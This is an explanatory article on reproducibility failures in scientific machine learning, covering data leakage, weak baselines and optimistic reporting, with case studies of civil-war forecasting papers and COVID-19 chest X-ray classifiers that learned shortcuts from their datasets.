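# The reproducibility crisis in scientific machine learning: self-selected datasets, weak baselines and optimistic reporting

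## What a machine-learning result in science claims, and how it can fail to hold

Scientific machine learning uses models fitted to data to predict, simulate or design in science or engineering. Meteorologists use such models to forecast the weather, biologists to work out the shapes of proteins, and engineers to replace simulations that take days to run. A typical paper introduces a new model, compares it with an older method and reports that the new one is more accurate, faster, or both. When outsiders have re-tested such comparisons, the new model's advantage has often shrunk, and sometimes the older method has done better. Some researchers call this a reproducibility crisis, after the one in psychology in the early 2010s, though others reject the term.

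### Fitting, testing and comparing

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to predict the strength of concrete blocks, meaning the pressure at which they crush. It has the recipe and measured strength of 1,000 blocks. Its model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer changes little by little until the formula's outputs come close to the recorded strengths of 800 of the blocks, the training set. A good match on those 800 proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them. So the laboratory keeps the other 200 apart as a test set and has the model predict their strengths from the recipes alone. The predictions are off by 3 megapascals on average.

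That average miss is the laboratory's metric, the rule that turns predictions into a score. A builder fears overestimates far more than underestimates, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. A useless model can also score well on some metrics. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99 percent accurate.

An error of 3 megapascals means little without a baseline, which is an existing or simple method used for comparison with a new model. If the engineers' standard formula is off by 5 megapascals on the same 200 blocks, the laboratory can report that machine learning cuts the error by 40 percent.

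The claim is about blocks that have not been poured yet, so the score on the 200 test blocks supports it only as far as the test resembles predicting the strength of new blocks. Suppose the 1,000 blocks came from 100 batches of ten, and the laboratory split them at random. Almost every test block then has blocks from the same batch in the training set, made to exactly the same recipe. The model can predict the test block's strength from the measured strengths of those blocks. For a new batch it has no such measurements, and its error might be 6 megapascals, which is worse than the old formula's.

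This is data leakage, a flaw that lets a model benefit during testing from information it would not have in real use. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, divide it into three types. The training and test data may mix, for instance when researchers fill in missing values in both sets together. The model may use an input that should not be available to it. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Or the test data may come from a different population than the one the claim is about, as when a claim about new patients is tested on patients already in the training data. The concrete laboratory made this last mistake, with batches instead of patients.

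Splitting the data by batch would fix that flaw, but all the cement might still have come from one supplier. The only way to learn how well the model predicts for other cement is to test it on some. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a source not used to build it, in this case blocks from another laboratory.

### Three ways to inflate a result

Developers who choose the test data for their own model may pick data that suit it, even without intending to deceive, and the score then overstates how well the model would do elsewhere. A weak baseline, one that performs worse than the best readily available method or runs under unfair conditions, exaggerates the new model's advantage. Optimistic reporting means publishing only the favourable runs, metrics and datasets, so that readers mistake the best results for typical ones.

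The example of concrete shows how much the reported gain depends on the baseline. If the laboratory took the standard formula's constants from a textbook, an afternoon spent refitting them to its own cement might reduce the formula's error from 5 megapascals to 3.2. The same model's gain over the formula would then fall from 40 percent to about 6 percent.

An experiment by Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, shows how optimistic reporting can arise. They trained a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple adjustable units, to fit a noisy curve. They ran the training 1,000 times, each from a different random starting point. Every run fitted the training stretch of the curve well. On a wider stretch, where the network had to extrapolate, the error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67.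 An author who retrained until they got a good run, and published only that run, could report less than half the average error without falsifying anything. The task was a toy, and deliberately hard for the network, so the size of the spread will not carry over to every problem, but authors can still pick a favorable run wherever they see their test scores before deciding what to publish.

Kutz and colleagues favour a hidden test set, in which only an outside referee holds the answers until the predictions are in. Developers then cannot tell which of their 1,000 runs scored best by chance, provided the referee limits how often they can submit. Hiding the answers does not help if the test data poorly represent real use. If all the hidden blocks contained the same supplier's cement, the score would be free of selection bias but of little use to a builder who buys cement elsewhere.

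### Evidence for a claim, a new method, or a contest entry

How much a flawed test matters depends on how researchers use the score. Kapoor and Narayanan limit their criticism to what they call ML-based science, where researchers use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. If a complex model forecasts civil wars much better than a simple one, a political scientist may conclude something about how wars begin, or about how predictable they are. That conclusion loses its support if the score is faulty.

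Methods research instead produces a model or training technique, whose performance on an artificial task can be of interest even when no scientific claim depends on it. In a modelling contest, a third party prepares the data and withholds the test answers from entrants until the end. This prevents much of the leakage that can easily occur in ordinary science, where the researcher building the model usually has the entire dataset. Engineers building a product can put a model into limited service and watch how it performs, and a rough idea of its quality is often enough for them, whereas a scientific claim may depend on a small difference between two models.

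The distinctions are less clear in practice. A learned solver for the equations of fluid flow is a method, but the claim that it beats the solvers physicists already have is a claim about the world, and physicists may change their tools because of it.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

In *What does research reproducibility mean?*, Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) found that the sciences lacked standard terms for reproducibility and warned that using such terms as a surrogate for truth can cause misunderstandings. They proposed distinguishing between methods, results and inferential reproducibility (The Publication Plan, 2016). Disputes over machine learning divide along roughly the same lines.

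The least demanding meaning of reproducibility is computational reproducibility, which means getting the same numbers from the authors' own code and data. A 2019 report by a committee of the US National Academies used "reproducibility" only in this sense. Two of the committee's members wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's *No Crisis but No Time for Complacency* that such a rerun should always succeed when authors report transparently and share their materials. In practice, reruns often fail. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams reran the analyses in 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent when they started from the authors' final, cleaned dataset, and 28.4 percent when they started from the raw data.

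Machine-learning experiments often cannot be rerun because the code is missing. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined the papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. They found that the share with public code rose for several years, then fell at all five conferences in 2025.

A more demanding test, which the National Academies committee called replicability, is to repeat the study with new data. For the concrete laboratory, a second team would pour its own blocks and fit its own model. The largest recent figures come from outside machine learning. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated studies behind 274 published claims and found the original pattern again for 151 of them, or 55.1 percent. Machine learning has an intermediate test, which is to write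 the program again from the description in the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Raff, who tried this with 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5 percent, counting a paper as a success when at least three quarters of its claims held up.

The third question is whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Goodman's closest term for this is "inferential reproducibility". Two scientists can agree on every number in a study and still draw different conclusions from it. According to Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), inferential reproducibility is much harder to determine than the other kinds and perhaps more important.

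A paper's result can be reproduced by rerunning its code even when its claim fails to hold. If the concrete laboratory publishes all its data and code, anyone who runs the code will get exactly 3 megapascals, because the code repeats the careless split by blocks instead of batches, and with it the leak. Kapoor and Narayanan reject computational reproducibility as a sufficient standard because a paper whose findings rest on a bug would count as reproducible. In their usage, an error in data, code or analysis that changes or undermines a paper's finding is a reproducibility failure, even if the code reruns exactly.

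The psychologist Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, gives an example from outside machine learning. In 2020 Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya published a study of whether research funded by the US National Institutes of Health draws on newer ideas than other research. They used words and phrases in titles and abstracts to represent ideas, dated each by its first appearance in the medical literature, and put their data in a public archive. Bishop opened the files and looked up a paper on multiple sexual partnerships among African-American crack smokers. The recorded "ideas" included "customer", "close friend" and "spouse", but Bishop could not find "crack", "cocaine" or "condom" anywhere in the database. Packalen and Bhattacharya had also counted a word once for each category it belonged to, and again for each category of the journal, so this one paper entered the analysis as 22 contributions.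 Rerunning the analysis would not reveal any of these problems. A reader has to look at the data to judge whether such counts measure the age of ideas.

A claim that fails on any of the three counts is not necessarily false. On the website for their paper, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that a failure means the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances than asserted. The concrete model might beat the old formula, given more batches and a proper split, but its makers have not shown that it does. Kapoor and Narayanan do not see such failures as a sign of carelessness; Narayanan has had several in his own applied work and expects more.

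### Whether to call it a crisis

The word "crisis" came from psychology and medicine, where it is common but contested. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Moher, 2024) reports that 72 percent of survey respondents agreed that biomedicine has a reproducibility crisis. However, only 7 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* notes that some authors prefer the term "credibility revolution", to stress the better methods that followed.

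Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons for calling the problem in machine learning a crisis. The first is that failures are systemic. Nearly everywhere researchers have systematically reviewed their own field's papers, they have found the same pitfalls, often in most of the papers reviewed. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The second reason is that researchers in different fields keep discovering the same errors separately, with no common remedy in place.

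Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, also write of a "significant reproducibility crisis", but they blame self-reporting, in which developers score their own models on test data they can see. They criticize weak baselines and reporting bias. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), an audit of fluid-equation solvers, had already made the same two criticisms. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues include methods research, which Kapoor and Narayanan leave aside. They have some stake in the diagnosis, because their paper also launches their own remedy, a contest with hidden test data.

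The most direct objection predates both papers. In 2019 several news outlets reported that machine learning was causing a crisis in science, after a talk by Genevera Allen of Rice University about published disease subtypes that did not reproduce. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, accepted Allen's examples but rejected the headlines. He argued that the researchers had reasoned badly and skipped necessary checks, as scientists have always done. He recalled influential studies from the 1930s on preschool and IQ, whose results critics soon traced to statistical artefacts, though nobody concluded that statistics was causing a crisis. Argamon is right that machine learning itself is not to blame, and Kapoor and Narayanan hardly disagree. Their case rests on how common the errors are, which his argument does not address.

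In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) presents machine learning as the leading example of reproducible research and credits its rapid progress to data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges. This view is mostly compatible with the crisis claim because the two sides are describing different work. Donoho describes a research culture built around shared data and open contests, while Kapoor and Narayanan write about scientists who borrow the models, often without the contests. Even in the culture Donoho describes, the recent fall in code sharing is a bad sign.

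The National Academies committee looked at science as a whole and concluded "no crisis, but no complacency". Two of its members explain that it saw no evidence of a crisis largely because the evidence was incomplete and difficult to assess, and the American Institute of Physics noted that the report generally refrained from estimating how widespread the problems were. That is much weaker than a finding that science is sound, and most of the reviews on Kapoor and Narayanan's list appeared later. The evidence in that list is also incomplete and hard to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan present it as a lower bound and not as a systematic sample, since different fields describe the same errors in different words and are hard to search together. Fields that already suspected problems may also have been the first to look for them. The list is strong evidence that the errors are widespread, but it can't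 show what share of all machine-learning results in science would fail a re-test.

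## Forecasting civil war: test data that leaked into training

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) tested whether findings on civil war forecasting would hold up once their flaws were corrected, which a count of flawed papers cannot show. Political scientists had begun to replace logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, with more complex models, and several papers in leading journals reported large gains. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper they reviewed that claimed such a gain, and the gains almost disappeared when they corrected it.

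### The forecasting task and the original claim

Civil war forecasting models usually estimate the risk that a war will begin in a given country in a given year, based on figures such as national income, population and how democratic the country is. Several of the studies use a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006. It covers 7,140 country-years, and a war began in about 1.6 percent of them.

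Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, so raising an input always moves the predicted risk in the same direction. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Unlike logistic regression, it can pick out a narrow band of values, such as countries whose farm exports make up between 5 and 6 percent of the economy. Boosted trees are also decision trees, but they are built one after another so that each can correct the errors of the earlier ones.

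Since a model that always predicts peace would be right 98.4 percent of the time, most of the studies use the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year in which a war began than to a randomly chosen one in which none did. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In 2016, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* that a random forest predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. In a 2018 comment on the paper with the same title, Wang lists an AUC of 0.91 for the random forest and 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82 for three well-known logistic models. These scores came from cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into equal parts and test on each part in turn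 after training on the others.

### A round of criticism that missed the leak

Gill (2018), the journal's editor, recalls in *Adventures in Replication* that two critiques of the paper arrived independently in 2017. Wang noticed that the area under the published curve was 0.97 instead of 0.91. Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn the curve from a model trained on the whole dataset and then tested on the same data. Wang corrected this and still found the random forest well ahead, with boosted trees further ahead at an AUC of 0.94.

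In the other, harsher critique, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg examined a separate test that Muchlinski and colleagues had reported for years after 2000. The posted code drew 737 probabilities at random from the model's predictions on its training data and attached them to the new country-years, so it made no predictions for those years. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then ran their own test, training on data up to 1989 and testing on data from 1990 to 2000. A score designed for rare events fell from 0.43 on the training data to 0.07 on the later years, and they saw no substantial improvement over logistic regression.

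Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, admitted both errors but stood by their findings. A member of the team had posted the wrong code and data for the later years and had then lost parts of the originals. The team rebuilt the analysis and got similar scores. They also objected that 1989 was a bad year to split the data, because the end of the Cold War had changed the pattern of civil wars. They cited Wang's scores in support, along with a 2017 paper by Colaresi and Mahmood, who had split the data at the same year and still found that random forests performed better.

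Wang, like Colaresi and Mahmood, used the dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had prepared, with its missing values already filled in. The two teams' results were therefore not independent confirmation.

### How the filled-in gaps gave away the outcome

Kapoor and Narayanan found these papers through a systematic search, which returned 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Of these, 15 forecast civil war and tested the forecasts on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

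The appendix to a 2022 Princeton University preprint traces the leak in the rebuilt analysis by Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95 percent of the entries in the test data for the years after 2000 were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values there at all. The 2016 paper did not mention this. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates a missing entry from the other entries in its row and from patterns in the rest of the data. They ran the imputation on the training and test data together and included the outcome, war or peace, among the entries it could use.

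Suppose a test row records a war but has no figure for farm exports. The imputation program uses the row's outcome and the training data, in which certain export figures tend to go with war, to fill in a figure typical of war. It fills gaps in peaceful rows with figures typical of peace in the same way. The filled-in figures therefore carry information about the outcome that the forecasting model is supposed to predict.

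Kapoor and Narayanan plotted farm exports, an important input for the random forest, before and after imputation. The values for war and peace overlapped considerably in the original data, but the imputed values did not overlap at all. After imputation, most peaceful rows fell in a narrow band. A random forest can learn such a band but logistic regression cannot, so the leak distorted the comparison between the methods as well as their scores.

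They checked the mechanism by simulating 2,000 cases, half war and half peace, with a single input that was somewhat higher for war. Then they deleted a share of the input's values, imputed the training and test data together, and measured a random forest's accuracy. Accuracy rose as they increased the deleted share to 95 percent, the most they tested, even though deleting data should make prediction harder.

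Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error by fitting the imputation on the training rows alone and using it to fill the test rows. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64. Among the logistic models, the one that had scored highest fell from 0.90 to 0.57. Another fell from 0.83 to 0.68, which put it slightly ahead of the forest.

These corrected scores are poor measurements. Almost every test entry is still an estimate, and the new imputation can give the same country a different share of rough terrain from year to year. Only 19 wars began in the 896 test rows, too few for a difference of 0.04 to mean much. Kapoor and Narayanan caution against using such a dataset to judge forecasts. The correction shows that these data never supported the claim that random forests are better than logistic regression, but it doesn't show that logistic regression is better.

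### Two papers that reused the dataset

Colaresi and Mahmood split the main dataset into training and test data themselves, as did Wang, rather than use the nearly empty test data for the years after 2000. About 17 percent of the main dataset's original entries had been missing, including about half of the figures for farm exports, and these had been imputed before the split. Even a careful split could not prevent leakage, because the imputation had already used the outcomes of rows that later became test rows.

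Kapoor and Narayanan also found 777 rows in which the value for war onset was missing from the original dataset but recorded as "peace" in the imputed version. They could not tell how this had happened because Muchlinski and colleagues had not shared the code for that step.

To correct the results, they went back to the original data and imputed the training and test rows separately. Colaresi and Mahmood's random forest dropped from 0.91 to 0.75, below the 0.79 of a logistic model from 2003. Wang's best boosted trees dropped from 0.94 to 0.82, and their lead over the best logistic model, which scored 0.81, shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

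Even that small lead depends on how Wang divided the data. Cross-validation shuffles the years, so a model may train on 1995 and then "forecast" 1980. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained only on earlier years and tested on later ones, the boosted trees scored 0.77 and the best logistic model 0.80. All these corrected scores may still be too high, because they rely on imputing the missing values in a whole test set at once, while a real forecaster often has to fill them in one new case at a time.

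The leak spread because Muchlinski and colleagues had published their dataset, but outsiders could find it only because all three teams had published their data and code. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg said they noticed the problems only when they read the paper and the code side by side. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have caught the errors in any of the four papers from the text alone.

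### Inputs that recorded the outcome

The fourth paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), was mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions and used civil war as a further example. Its error was in the choice of inputs, not the handling of missing values. The researchers used nearly all the columns of a dataset by Fearon and Laitin, including some that record the outcome in another form. One column gives another research project's count of civil wars in progress. Another gives the rebels' aim, which the dataset records only when a war has begun, so any entry in that column shows that a war began.

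The Princeton University preprint lists 17 such columns. Four of them, including income and population, are ordinary inputs that are a problem only because of their timing, since a war can change a country's income in the year it breaks out. Fearon and Laitin had avoided this by using earlier values. Kapoor and Narayanan did the same and removed the other 13 columns.

Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one would begin, and they reported accuracy instead of AUC. Their boosted trees were 99.0 percent accurate and their logistic regression 98.7 percent. They compared both with a weak baseline that always predicts peace, which is 86.1 percent accurate. Because wars tend to last for years, a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome is 97.5 percent accurate. After the correction, the boosted trees scored 97.4 percent and logistic regression 97.2 percent,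 so neither beat that rule.

The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best ordinary logistic regression, before and after correction. In the first row, correction changes which logistic model is best. Wang's scores in the table come from a stricter form of cross-validation than those in the comment's main text.

| Paper | Metric | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
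|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

The logistic models had no special advantage in these comparisons. Researchers had built them to explain past wars, and nobody had tuned them to forecast new ones.

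The corrected tests may be too small to reveal a modest advantage for complex models, though the papers had claimed large ones. Nine of the twelve papers with usable code gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated one for a 2020 model by Blair and Sambanis, whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its reported AUC was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.95. With so few wars to test on, a small advantage for either method would be very hard to establish.

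### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds of leakage, which they group under the same three headings they used in 2022. The civil-war papers contain three of the eight kinds.

Four kinds of leakage come from mixing training and test data. Researchers may have no separate test set. They may prepare the two sets together, as in the imputation of the war data. They may also choose which inputs to keep after looking at both sets, or leave copies of the same record in both. Copies can arise when a researcher has few patients with a disease, duplicates their records to balance the data, and only then splits it into training and test sets.

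Illegitimate inputs, such as a count of wars in progress, are a separate category with no subcategories. Whether an input is legitimate depends on what a forecaster would know at the time, which only someone familiar with the subject can judge.

The remaining three kinds arise when the test data do not represent the cases the claim is about. The test cases may be older than the training cases, as happens when researchers shuffle the years. They may be related to the training cases, as when proteins from one family end up on both sides of the split. Or the sample may be skewed, as in one study of autism diagnosis that left out the borderline cases. Those are the hardest to diagnose, so the score overstated how well the model would do with the people who come to a clinic.

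Kapoor and Narayanan count a skewed sample as leakage, though earlier writers did not. They argue that it has the same cause as other leakage, a correlation in the test data that will not hold in the cases of interest, and the same effect, an inflated score. One can still object that nothing leaks when a researcher omits difficult patients. The choice of definition matters mostly for counting affected papers, because a broader definition includes more of them.

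### What the survey counts

The survey of leakage in other fields covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields when it was published in 2023. By May 2024, the list on the Princeton University website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Of these papers, Kapoor and Narayanan examined only the civil-war studies themselves. For the rest, they collected reviews by researchers who had checked work in their own fields, and added up the papers in which the reviewers had found leakage. They had 20 reviews for the 2022 preprint, 22 for the published version and 41 by 2024.

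The total depends on what counts as an affected paper. The 2022 preprint gave 329, and the version published a year later gave 294. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, while the current list includes only 16 and 22 of them. Those two reductions, partly offset by 19 papers from two added neuroimaging reviews, account for the whole difference.

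The list is a poor basis for estimating how common leakage is across science. Twenty-one of the 41 reviews do not give the number of papers examined, and some are comments on a single faulty study. The other 20 covered 1,014 papers and found leakage in 560, or 55 percent, but a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560. The rates range from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in satellite imaging, and the reviewers applied different standards.

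The count also misses some errors, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and the civil-war leaks were not visible in the papers. But it includes papers whether the leak barely changed their scores or invalidated their conclusions.

### How much each kind inflates a score

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the size of the effect on 2,047 public tabular datasets where the task is to sort cases into two classes. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows and 18 inputs. For each experiment, Roth ran the same analysis twice on every dataset, once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak. Both runs used the same data split and random seed, so any difference in AUC comes from the leak. Most experiments used logistic regression and random forests.

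Roth sorts the results into four classes according to how the leak works. These classes cut across Kapoor and Narayanan's headings because selecting inputs and rescaling them can both mix training and test data but have very different effects.

| Class in Roth | Example of the leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Rescaling training and test data together | 0.005 at most |
| Selection | Choosing the best of ten models on the test data | +0.040 |
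| Selection | Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 in one experiment, +0.016 in another |
| Memorisation | Training on copies of test rows, at a rate of 10 percent | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Boundary | Shuffling data in which patterns change over time | +0.023 |

Rescaling all inputs to a common scale before splitting the data, which textbooks often warn about, made almost no difference in these experiments. The scale depends on averages over the whole dataset, and adding the test rows hardly changes those averages. Doing three such steps in a row even lowered the score slightly, by 0.007.

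Choosing among models on the test data raised the score in 92 percent of the datasets. Part of that rise reflects real differences between the models, because Roth's correct run picked one at random. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90 percent of the gain at the median dataset size, but only about 10 percent at 10,000 rows. The gain from choosing a lucky seed almost vanishes by 5,000 rows, but datasets in medicine and political science are often much smaller.

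Copies of test rows in the training data distort results more when there are more of them and when the model can memorise single cases. At a duplication rate of 10 percent, the effect is smaller than that of choosing a model on the test data, but it reached 0.073 at the most extreme settings. In a separate experiment, Roth duplicated the rarer cases to balance the data, which inflated the AUC by 0.25 with 50 rows and by 0.07 with 2,000.

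The figure for changes over time comes from only 14 datasets with genuine dates, and the AUC rose in 57 percent of them. As a control, Roth used 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should help little in predicting future ones, and found no inflation. So shuffling the years does harm mainly when the patterns drift, as they do in credit card fraud. Standard benchmarks rarely contain such drift, and a random split hides it when they do.

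Correcting the imputation in the war data lowered the complex models' AUC by between 0.12 and 0.30, far more than any average in the table, although by Roth's classes the imputation looks like a harmless preparatory step that used all the data. The likely reason is that the imputation used the outcome. In a pair of Roth's experiments, the step that used the outcome also had the larger effect. Replacing categories with arbitrary numbers over the whole dataset added 0.0006 to the AUC, while replacing each category with its average outcome added 0.021. Advice to worry less about preparatory steps should therefore apply only to steps that do not use the outcome.

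Roth did not study data whose missing values are informative, or inputs that stand in for the outcome, so the experiments do not cover the errors in the four civil-war papers very well. The experiments also leave out neural networks and use tidy public tables instead of hospital records or company logs. Roth introduced each leak deliberately, and accidental leaks may be larger or smaller. The raw result files are not yet public. Roth develops software meant to prevent leakage, though the experiments did not use it.

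Roth advises against applying the ranking to medical or time-dependent work without checking that it holds there. It is not yet known whether it holds for images and text.

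## Detecting COVID-19 in chest scans: datasets assembled from whatever was available

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, medical researchers wanted models that could recognise the disease in a chest X-ray or a CT scan, which combines many X-rays into a three-dimensional picture. Some countries had too few RT-PCR tests, the standard laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, and some patients who tested negative already had visible changes in their lungs. But many researchers had no usable dataset. Papers on chest X-rays reported accuracies of 88 to 99 percent, though much of that success came from the way researchers had put their images together.

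### A review of the first year's papers

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. They kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and 319 after reading the full texts. They then dropped every paper that described its method too poorly for others to repeat it, which left 61 in their preprint. The final review, published in 2021, covered 62, and the University of Cambridge (2021) reported that none of the 62 models was fit for clinical use.

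The last screening step excluded 215 deep-learning papers for inadequate documentation. Of these, 61 percent did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen their final model, and 58 percent did not properly explain how they had prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues judged only the text, even when public code supplied the missing details, and they acknowledge that this excluded several high-quality papers. Their verdict is therefore best supported for the 62 papers they examined closely.

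In their preprint, Roberts and colleagues rated the risk of bias in 61 papers across four areas: the patients, the inputs, the outcomes and the analysis. Fifty-four papers had a high risk in at least one area, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The choice of patients was the worst area, with 45 papers at high risk and only six at low risk. Forty-seven papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data, and only 13 published their code.

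### How merging tied the disease to the source

In spring 2020, most papers took their COVID-19 images from one public repository, which Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues had compiled from scientific publications and websites. It held 144 frontal X-rays that April, when Maguolo and Nanni used it for *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020). Researchers took images of healthy lungs and ordinary pneumonia from older collections, some with more than 100,000 images. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository with 50 healthy ones from another collection and reported 98 percent accuracy.

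The healthy images in that study came from children. Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same collection for comparison, often without mentioning that its patients were between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing adults from children.

Scans of patients with and without the disease also came from different hospitals and machines. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front instead of the back, so a model may associate the view with severe disease. Doctors tend to publish unusual or severe cases, so images from journals are a poor sample of the patients who arrive at a clinic. Many repositories let anyone upload images, with no assurance that the patients had COVID-19.

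Merging could also put the same scan into a dataset twice. Roberts and colleagues call collections assembled from other datasets and released under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset did not realise that one of its parts already contained another. A researcher who trains on one collection and tests on a second may therefore be testing on training images without knowing it. In one of the 13 papers that claimed external validation, the "external" dataset included both of the collections used for training.

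### A model that recognises only the hospital

A hypothetical example shows how a model can score highly without learning anything about the disease. Researchers combine 500 scans from hospital A, all of COVID-19 patients, with 500 from hospital B, all taken before the pandemic. Technicians at A mark the right side of each image with a boxed "R", while those at B use a plain letter. The researchers train a model on a random 800 of the scans and test it on the remaining 200. The model learns only that a box means COVID-19, and it classifies all 200 correctly.

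Hospital A then tries the model on its next 200 patients with a cough, 40 of whom have COVID-19. Every scan has the box, so the model classifies all 200 as infected and is right 20 percent of the time. At hospital B, with the same mix of patients, it classifies everyone as uninfected, so it is 80 percent accurate but misses every case. Its AUC is 0.5 at both hospitals, no better than guessing, because it assigns the same risk to every patient within each hospital.

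Guessing the disease from the hospital would often be right even if the link between the two were imperfect. If each hospital had supplied 450 scans of one kind and 50 of the other, this rule would still be right 90 percent of the time on the merged data.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its dataset but is not reliably connected to the disease. Randomly splitting the dataset into training and test sets cannot expose the problem, because the shortcut works equally well in both. In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, it falls under test data that do not represent the cases of interest.

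Maguolo and Nanni checked whether a real network could learn such a rule. They blacked out a square in the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four public collections the image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999.

They then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, with the lungs still hidden. This time the test images without COVID-19 came from a collection that the network had not seen. The AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which collection they had left out. The lowest score, worse than guessing, was for the children's X-rays, which looked less like the other comparison images than the COVID-19 images did. The edges of the images were therefore enough to identify a source, but they predicted the disease poorly once the sources changed. The experiment proved that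 a model could use this shortcut, but not that the published models had done so.

### What the networks responded to

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks using the methods of the published papers. Their first dataset, built in the usual way, combined Cohen's repository, which by then held 408 X-rays from 262 patients, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Their second came from one region of Spain and contained 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others.

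Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. If so, a network with an AUC of 0.98 would drop to about 0.74.

In the reverse test, networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset. The researchers had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts, but the Spanish images still came from two collections. One hospital had supplied all the images without COVID-19, while several had supplied the COVID-19 images, at a different time.

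DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, did no better on outside images. Some Spanish patients had tested positive with no signs on their X-ray, which would make the second dataset harder. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

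They also trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to redraw X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as if they had it, and vice versa. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the side markers and image borders too.

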